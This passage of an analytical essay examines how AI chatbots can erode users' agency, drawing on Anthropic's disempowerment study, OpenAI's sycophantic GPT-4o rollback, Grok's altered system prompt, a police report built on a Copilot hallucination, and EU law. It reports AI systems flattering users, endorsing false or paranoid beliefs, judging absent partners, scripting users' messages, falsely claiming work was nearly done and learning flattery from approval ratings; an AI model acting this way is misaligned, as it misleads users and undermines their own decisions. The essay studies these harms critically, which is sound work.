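In the conversations with reality distortion potential, the AI seldom invented facts. More often, it agreed too readily with what the user already believed or gave precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. For example, when users asked what another person was thinking, it confidently told them. In some severe cases, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as evidence that someone was spying on them, and the AI agreed. They then made larger claims, and it agreed with those too.

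In conversations about value judgments, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong, and the AI judged people it knew only from the user's account. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users rarely objected.

People most often handed over actions by having the AI write a complete script. In one cluster, people had it write romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges per conversation. It chose the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. The users appeared to send each message as written and came straight back for the next one.

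This resembles a control loop in engineering, with the user as both sensor and actuator. She reports what the other person said, the AI works out a reply, and she sends it. She may still have chosen the goal of winning this person's affection. But if the AI also decides whether the relationship is worth pursuing, as it did in some of the conversations about value judgments, then she decides little herself.

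Sharma and colleagues call distortion *actualised* when it seems to have happened. They found signs of actualised reality distortion in about 720 conversations (0.048 percent) and of actualised action distortion in about 270 (0.018 percent). Some people in the first group had ended relationships or confronted others because of beliefs the AI had endorsed. Most still held those beliefs. People in the second group had sent messages that the AI wrote or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, feeling that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

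Regret is an imperfect sign of lost control. Suppose two people send the same AI-written message to their former partners, and one gets a warm reply while the other is blocked. Both handed over the same decision, but probably only the one who was blocked will complain to the AI. She might also be blaming the AI when she would have written something just as unwise herself. Many people who acted against their values may never have returned to the conversation to say so, which is why Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low.

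### Who is most exposed, and whether the problem is growing

Sharma and colleagues also rated four *amplifying factors*, which aren't disempowering themselves but might make disempowerment more likely.

- Vulnerability means that the user is in distress or going through a major upheaval. It was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations.
- Attachment means a strong emotional bond with the AI, for instance as a romantic partner. It was severe in about 1 in 1,200.
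- Reliance and dependency means that the user struggles to function without the AI. It was severe in about 1 in 2,500, including people who asked whether to shower or eat first.
- Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior, such as a guru or a "Master". It was severe in about 1 in 3,900.

Disempowerment potential and signs that it had led to harm were generally more common when a factor was more severe. This doesn't prove that the factors cause the harm. Someone whose marriage is ending has more opportunities to send a message she will regret, whether or not an AI helps her write it. The same model also rated the factors and the harm from the same transcript, so rating a user as fragile may have influenced its other ratings.

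Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The increase came around the time Anthropic released two new models, but it was gradual, which suggests the releases weren't the only cause. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

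One possible explanation is that users had fewer basic failures, such as broken code, to complain about. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 50 are complaints about basic failures. If better models halve those complaints, 75 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5 to 6.7 percent, although the number is still 5. People may also have become more willing to tell an AI about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

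### Approval and training

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds. This fits the experiments in which people preferred a flattering AI. Conversations with signs of actualised action distortion had below-average approval, as one would expect if the signs include regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still approved more often than average, and they would have had little reason to complain if they still held those beliefs.

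The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they can't show whether users liked the disempowering part. A user might rate a conversation highly because the AI was patient for an hour, despite its judgment of her husband. The ratings also don't show how she would have rated a reply that asked what she wanted from the marriage.

Developers who train a model on approval would still have reason to worry. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, favours disempowering answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might invite such an answer, for example because the user asks what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Another model then wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering.

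The researchers then had a preference model choose the best answer from groups of different sizes. With a group of one it has no choice, and the larger the group, the more its preference affects which answer wins. If it favoured disempowering answers, they should win more often as the groups grow, and less often if it disfavoured them. With a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share of winning answers that were disempowering hardly changed.

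This is better than the thumbs alone would suggest, but a developer who uses such a model can't expect it to reduce disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 was also an unreliable judge. It sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, or on identical advice because only one version added a phrase like "but you know best". That phrase would have given Mara no new reasons and probably wouldn't have changed what she did.

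### How accurate the ratings are

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, for 350 labels in total. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as that person 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. Coming within one level is a weak test because there are only four levels. If all four were equally common, random guessing would come within one level 62.5 percent of the time, and a model that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe cases. Because only one person labelled the conversations, the check also did not measure how often two people would agree.

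Rare ratings need a more demanding check than common ones. About 1,140 conversations were rated as having severe reality distortion potential, roughly 1 in 100 of those that passed the first filter. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 100 of those as severe, nearly all of the severe cases could be mistakes, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The cluster descriptions make it unlikely that most of the severe cases are mistakes, though models wrote those descriptions too.

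The first filter also missed some relevant conversations. When the researchers tested it on 5,000 other conversations, it removed about 12 percent of those with moderate or severe potential. It is unclear whether these omissions outweigh the false alarms.

The evidence of actual harm is weaker. For distorted beliefs and actions, the researchers adjusted their instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of examples. They found no similar examples of actualised value judgment distortion, either in those tests or in the main sample. They still report that conversations flagged for it in the feedback data had low approval, but this result deserves little weight.

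Each transcript also records only one conversation. If Mara showed the assistant's answer to her sister and they argued about it for two hours, her transcript would look the same as if she had consulted nobody else. A person might also let the assistant make one small decision a day in separate conversations, each of which would look harmless by itself.

Anthropic also has an interest in how its product looks. A Claude model filtered the conversations, rated them and described the results, and outsiders can't read the transcripts to check. But the findings aren't flattering, two of the researchers work elsewhere, and the team has published its rating instructions so others can apply them to other chatbots.

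The company's interest may be easier to see in how it interprets the results. Anthropic writes that users aren't "passively manipulated", because they ask for these answers and voluntarily give up their agency, while Claude obliges. People did ask, but someone who asks whether she was in the wrong presumably wants a true answer and hasn't agreed to hear that she was right whatever happened. If the AI would have reassured her either way, Klenk would call this manipulation even though she started the conversation.

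### Advice on what to do next

Anthropic has since studied conversations like Mara's more directly. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after allowing for repeated users. In about 6 percent, or roughly 38,000, people asked what they personally should do. Health accounted for 27 percent of these, careers for 26 percent and relationships for 12 percent.

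An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. It was also more common when people objected to what Claude had said (18 percent) than when they didn't (9 percent). We would expect a person with her own judgment to object, and experiments on overreliance count objecting to wrong advice as a success. But if the assistant agrees with Mara just because she objected, she learns nothing about whether she was right. She may even become surer of her first opinion, because she believes she has won an argument.

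Anthropic used such conversations to design training for later models. In a test on real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic answers on relationships about half as often as the previous model. The two models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic doesn't claim the new training caused the improvement.

In 22 percent of the guidance conversations, people mentioned that they had looked for help elsewhere, for instance from friends or professionals. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Transcripts therefore can't establish how far the AI determined what people did. Researchers have to ask people what happened after the conversation.

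### What daily users say about their own agency

Between April and July 2025, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Their paper, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, is an ethnography, a study of people in their ordinary surroundings. Participants recorded short videos of their AI use. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, sometimes with a friend or relative present, and spoke to 12 of them again later.

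Most participants said AI had made them more able to shape their lives. They said it helped them get tasks done, think more clearly, manage their feelings and deal with other people. A few also felt better able to deal with large institutions. Liam (all names are pseudonyms) fixed a door after an AI identified a part from a photograph. Charmaine believed AI had improved how she spoke at work, and that as a result her male colleagues respected her more and her pay had risen. Koh used it to learn enough about autism to judge the clinicians treating his son.

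People who felt these gains rarely changed how they used AI after it failed them. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot. She also credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult, and said it had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to more than 80.

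In the philosophical argument, Mara could say that she would stop following the assistant if it let her down. Rhonda's case suggests that people may keep following an assistant even after an obvious and expensive failure. Beacock and colleagues argue that older theories of trust in machines don't explain such behaviour, because in those theories trust grows when a machine performs well and falls when it makes mistakes. Their participants seemed instead to consider whether the benefits of using AI were worth the errors. One of them, a salesman named Teddy, accepted a small chance of a wrong answer if a mistake would do little damage.

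Teddy's reasoning is sensible, and people can keep using a source without believing it. A medical student named Sal said he had never trusted AI, so it couldn't break his trust. But when a chatbot invented an important figure while advising him on investments, he noticed only after a long conversation. He needed to check the answers as well as distrust them.

The sample may also make people look more tolerant of errors than they are. Beacock and colleagues deliberately recruited daily users, so they interviewed no one who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. Google paid for the research and employed several of the researchers, although most participants mainly used ChatGPT, a competitor's product.

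### Whether feeling in control is evidence of being in control

The participants with the least predictable lives tended to use AI for the most sensitive matters and to report the largest gains. One of them, Angela, had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called the chatbot her adviser and "big sister", and said it had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and have an abusive manager fired.

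Sharma and colleagues' raters might well have flagged Angela's conversations for vulnerability, reliance and moral verdicts on people known only from her account. She would say that AI had given her control of her life. She could be right if her partner and manager were as bad as she believed, because she would then have acted on her own values and an accurate view of the world. But she would probably feel just as strong and grateful if the chatbot had exaggerated their faults to agree with her, and neither a transcript nor an interview with her would show whether it had.

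A feeling of control is good evidence only if people have it more often when they are in control than when they aren't. Suppose 90 percent of people who control a decision feel in control of it, but so do 80 percent of people who don't control it. If half of all people are in control, learning that someone feels in control raises the chance that they are in control from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

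Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the second is probably high. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, few people noticed that an assistant had a hidden aim, and most described it as helpful. The Claude users who acted on false beliefs rated their conversations well. Beacock and colleagues say that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be greater confidence without new skills or material benefits.

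Participants' reports are more convincing where someone else could check them. Someone could check whether Liam's door works, and a blood test could show whether Angela's prediabetes is gone, but no test could show that Rhonda has reached 80 percent of her potential. The blood test still wouldn't show whether the chatbot helped, because Angela might have changed her diet without it.

Beacock and colleagues found that people with little confidence in their own judgment tended to defer more to AI, while more confident people moved on when a chatbot got stuck. One user, Lila, kept asking AI to revise her work emails, got stuck in draft after draft, and blamed herself for the wasted time. She said she had come to believe that whatever ChatGPT wrote was much better than anything she could write. Someone who believes this has no grounds for rejecting a draft that doesn't say what she means.

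Participants also distinguished between control over their own lives and control over AI's effect on society. Elsa, an actor and care worker in Germany, felt more capable at work but still powerless over AI's effect on society, which she said was "just going to happen".

### Reliance over weeks and months

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so every day. About four in ten used them to search for information, one in ten for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship (Pew Research Center, 2026). Around three in ten said that chatbots helped to keep them informed, while 5 percent said that chatbots made them less well informed. However, people whom a chatbot had misinformed would probably also say that it helped to keep them informed.

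*Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Sharma and colleagues describe the same work as a randomised trial that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Beacock's participants described, though they had chosen to make AI part of their daily lives.

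Researchers often measure dependence with questionnaires, in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots". *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares the answers of young adults who consider themselves dependent with the answers of those who don't, across several of these questionnaires. The two groups differed mostly on statements about reliance, such as needing a chatbot to be always available. These answers are useful for identifying people who are already worried, but someone who hasn't noticed how much she relies on AI could score low on the questionnaire and also say she isn't dependent.

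Following people over time avoids part of this problem. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a study, carried out with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. At the start and the end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to talk about personal matters, preference for a human fell by 10.3 percent and preference for an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Preferences also changed substantially in the group assigned to open-ended conversations, but hardly at all in the group assigned to non-personal topics. Because the researchers assigned the topics, lonelier people choosing to discuss personal things is unlikely to explain the difference between the personal and non-personal groups.

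That objection does apply to a finding about how much people used the chatbot. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that in a four-week study by Fang and colleagues, apparently the same one, heavier users ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. Heavy use may have caused this, but people who were becoming lonelier may also have turned to the chatbot more.

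Even a small change in whom people prefer to ask could affect how well they can check advice. If a month of evening conversations made Mara more inclined to ask the assistant personal questions, she would be less likely to show its answer to her sister, who knows their father and could tell her what it had left out.

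## Incidents and court rulings on who made the decision

A chatbot transcript usually ends before the person acts on the advice. When a decision leads to a lawsuit or a public dispute, others review it, and some can demand documents and question witnesses. Companies also sometimes publish accounts of their own failures. These records can show that whoever had the right to decide had little influence on the outcome.

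### A credit score as a decision

A woman known in court papers as OQ applied for a loan in Germany. The lender turned her down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA gives people a score that predicts whether they will repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and wouldn't say what went into the calculation or how each element was weighted. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

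Any adviser could offer the same defence, and it was formally correct because the lender had the right to grant or refuse the loan. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the law. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

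The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The CJEU found three conditions in the article's wording.

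- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include a calculated credit score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which is a form of automated processing.
- The decision must have a serious effect on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

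The judges concluded that calculating a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender keeps formal authority over the loan, but the agency has much of the real authority.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would have a right to an explanation, but SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its scores, because it would not have made a decision. The lender couldn't explain it, because lenders generally don't have that information.

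The judges treated the score itself as the decision, so a human who later follows it doesn't take it outside Article 22. They did not examine how carefully the bank's employees think about each application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement made no difference, because staff followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. That goes a little further than the judges did, since they left open whether the bank's own refusal was also an automated decision.

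The finding about "almost all cases" also concerns only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score and also turn down many people with high ones, for instance because they earn too little. A low score would then work as a veto, and the bank would decide the other cases itself. As with Mara's hundred pieces of good advice, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether a clerk copies the score or checks every file. To know whether a lender draws strongly on a score, a court therefore has to find out how the lender's staff use it.

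Under the judgment, this kind of scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract between the person and the company responsible for the data, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the decision. The National Law Review reports that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

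The court's reasoning could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, the city's data protection commissioner discussed its implications for AI and compared credit agencies to AI systems that prepare decisions. Article 22 protects people from decisions that others make about them, so Mara might have been able to invoke it if the firm in the other city had used software to reject her application. But it gives her no obvious protection against bad advice about her own decisions.

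### A football match that never happened

In November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv at home, with no tickets for the visiting supporters. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reconstructs how this happened. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, set out his preliminary views in a letter to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing.

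West Midlands Police recommended excluding the visiting supporters to Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group. On 16 October the group agreed, and its chair wrote to the club advising it to cut the visitors' ticket allocation to zero. The group had formal authority over this advice, and Craig Guildford, the force's chief constable, told Cooke he had informed the Home Secretary that the decision was ultimately the group's. But Cooke concludes that the police made their case so emphatically that the group's members had "little or no option" but to accept it. An unusually large number of senior officers had also attended the meetings.

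After public criticism, the group arranged to meet again on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report to help it reconsider the issue. The report stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Someone in the force had searched using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and the result included the match.

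Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes the invented match as a claim the force used to help justify the ban. The AI's influence is less certain, because the group had agreed to the ban eight days before it received the report. Cooke reviewed recordings of the two earlier briefings and found that the officers had not mentioned the match. He still thinks the commanders would have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they chose their recommendation, but he gives no date for the Copilot search. The invented match may therefore have influenced the police from the start, or only helped to keep the ban in place.

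Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and traces only this one to AI. The report also said Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into a river in Amsterdam. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report said 5,000 officers were deployed there, but Dutch commanders said 1,200. Cooke attributes the exaggeration to confirmation bias about how the supporters would behave. An officer who expected the visitors to cause trouble would have had little reason to check another fixture.

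The force had a procedure that might have caught the mistake, but some of the material never passed through its intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. To the advisory group reading the report, the match looked like something the police knew. Hardwig pointed out that a chain of people relying on each other's word has to end with someone who has the evidence. The group relied on the force, and the force relied on Copilot, but nobody in this chain had evidence of the match.

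The AI's role nearly went undiscovered. In November *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police didn't recognise some of the report's claims. Guildford told both the inspectors and a committee of MPs that the force had not used AI. According to Steerpike, a columnist at *The Spectator*, Guildford had blamed "one individual doing one Google search". But another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from Copilot and called it an AI hallucination. In January 2026 Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee, which Birmingham Live reproduces in *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full*. He said he had honestly believed the earlier explanation, which would mean that the head of the force did not know where the report's information had come from.

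West Midlands News reported that the Home Secretary told Parliament she had lost confidence in Guildford but couldn't dismiss him. The police watchdog began investigating officers, staff and the former chief constable, and wrote to MPs about it in August 2026 (Home Affairs Committee, *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct*, 2026).

### Users who trained their own adviser

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

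In training, OpenAI scores its models' answers on several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers. The signal was often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

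Users' approval influenced the result a second time before the launch. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

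OpenAI had the formal right to release the model, and it was responsible for the mistake. But its staff, much like a bank clerk with a credit score, could have overruled the numbers and followed them instead. The users whose approval shaped the model did not decide anything either, at least not knowingly. Someone who gave a thumbs up to a kind answer about her divorce was rating that answer, without meaning to support a model that would encourage a stranger to quit his job.

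OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and the company doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. Its account is therefore better evidence that flattery can get past a developer's checks than that this signal caused it. It is even weaker evidence of how users were affected, because OpenAI describes how the model behaved but not what anyone did as a result. Evidence of those effects has to come from experiments such as those by Cheng and colleagues.

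OpenAI found the problem by watching how people used the new model for two days after the release. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before a launch and to hold back a model whose behaviour is a concern, even when users like it. It also plans to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which may help with flattery that people soon tire of. This would help less with the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study who appeared to have acted on false beliefs and still rated their conversations favourably.

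OpenAI first tried to limit the harm by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. It did this late on the Sunday night, before the rollback. Editing these instructions is faster than retraining a model, but a bad edit can cause harm just as quickly.

### One edit to everyone's answers

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In May 2025, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics, such as why business software is hard to replace. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* describes the claims as largely lacking evidence and reproduces xAI's explanation. According to the company, someone changed Grok's system prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May so that it would give a specific response on a political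 topic. xAI said the change violated its policies and bypassed its review process.

xAI did not name the person or publish the wording of the change. When a user asked, Grok generated a reply attributing the change to "some rogue employee". The reply is poor evidence because nobody at xAI vouched for it, and the model may have been elaborating on the company's public statement.

xAI had the right to decide what instructions Grok should follow. For a short time, though, one person with access to the prompt determined what a great many users read, without persuading colleagues or any of those users first. There is no sign that this person also determined what the users believed. The remarks were so out of place that people passed around screenshots of them. This is also how the change came to light. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users would have had much less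 reason to suspect anything.

An earlier incident was harder for readers to notice than irrelevant mentions of South Africa in answers about software. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, in February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Someone reading an answer about politics can't see which sources are missing from it.

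People who edit a chatbot's system prompt may not get the behaviour they want. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions after the chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. An employee who rewrites the instructions can change every answer at once without being able to predict them all.

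After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its review process and have staff monitor answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts would help outsiders notice a slanted instruction, provided the published text matches the one in use, but it wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training. Unlike the user in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, Grok's users also couldn't count on its instructions staying the same, since someone could change them overnight.

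### Why known incidents are a poor guide to how common they are

The well-documented Grok incident proved that a company's review process can fail to stop an employee from rewriting a chatbot's instructions. But one case can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other changes went unnoticed or how many attempts reviewers stopped.

Known incidents are also a poor guide to which kinds are most common. Suppose that in one year employees make 10 crude changes to chatbots' instructions and 100 subtle ones, and the public finds out about 9 of the crude ones and 2 of the subtle ones. Anyone who collected news reports would conclude that most such changes are crude, although subtle ones were ten times as common. Similarly, the invented football match became public because the ban was controversial enough to attract journalists, MPs and inspectors, and few police reports get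 that much attention. Counting unreported errors would require a different method, such as checking a random sample of police reports against their sources.

The SCHUFA case is partly an exception, because the judges relied on a finding about how banks generally treat low scores. But that finding came from one court and concerned one kind of decision.

### The EU's rule against manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that manipulates people in certain harmful ways. Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that the Act's prohibitions aim to prevent AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". That aim is close to the worry that Mara is an actuator, but Article 5(1)(a) covers much less than that worry.

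A system must meet three conditions to break the rule. It must use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. These techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), this means the system must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause her to make one she would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

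The words "or the effect" came from a change during drafting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text also covers systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. The European Commission's guidelines, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes as non-binding, treat deception similarly. According to DLA Piper's summary of the draft guidelines, a system that uses manipulative techniques can be covered even if no human intended to deceive anyone. A developer therefore can't escape the rule just by showing that a chatbot learned to deceive users without instructions.

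The secretly sponsored adviser deceives Mara about why it recommends the job, and she may accept an offer she would have declined. But a disappointing year in a new city may not count as significant harm. The case would be stronger if her father fell and lay injured because nobody lived nearby, since harm to another person also counts. It would be harder to prove that the flattering adviser changed Mara's decision, because she was already leaning towards the job. The same difficulty would arise with many users of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

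Nobody can observe what a particular person would have done with a different adviser. A regulator could still run an experiment like that of Sabour and colleagues, which would show how many decisions the system changed but not which people's decisions they were.

The Act also permits some influence that philosophers would call manipulation, as long as it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists examples that the guidelines consider unlikely to cause such harm, including subliminal techniques that encourage people to stop smoking. Those techniques are plainly manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, since the smoker can't notice the influence.

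Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left that date unchanged.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 is about people who supervise an AI system or act on its output. It applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, so it probably doesn't cover a general assistant that someone asks about a job offer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it if necessary. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation.

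The article names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and singles out systems that give people recommendations. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, but awareness may not help much. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people usually followed a chatbot's wrong answers even though they were free to reject them, and the research on warnings is discouraging. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a clerk who has four minutes for each file may know about automation bias and still only have time to accept the score.

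The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, whereas the general rule only requires that people be able to override the system. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt if EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate.

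Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendment, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their designs change significantly. Those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

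Even if Article 14 had been in force and had covered Copilot, it would have done little for the members of Birmingham's safety advisory group. It protects people who know they are looking at an AI system's output, and the members did not know that the police report they were reading contained any.
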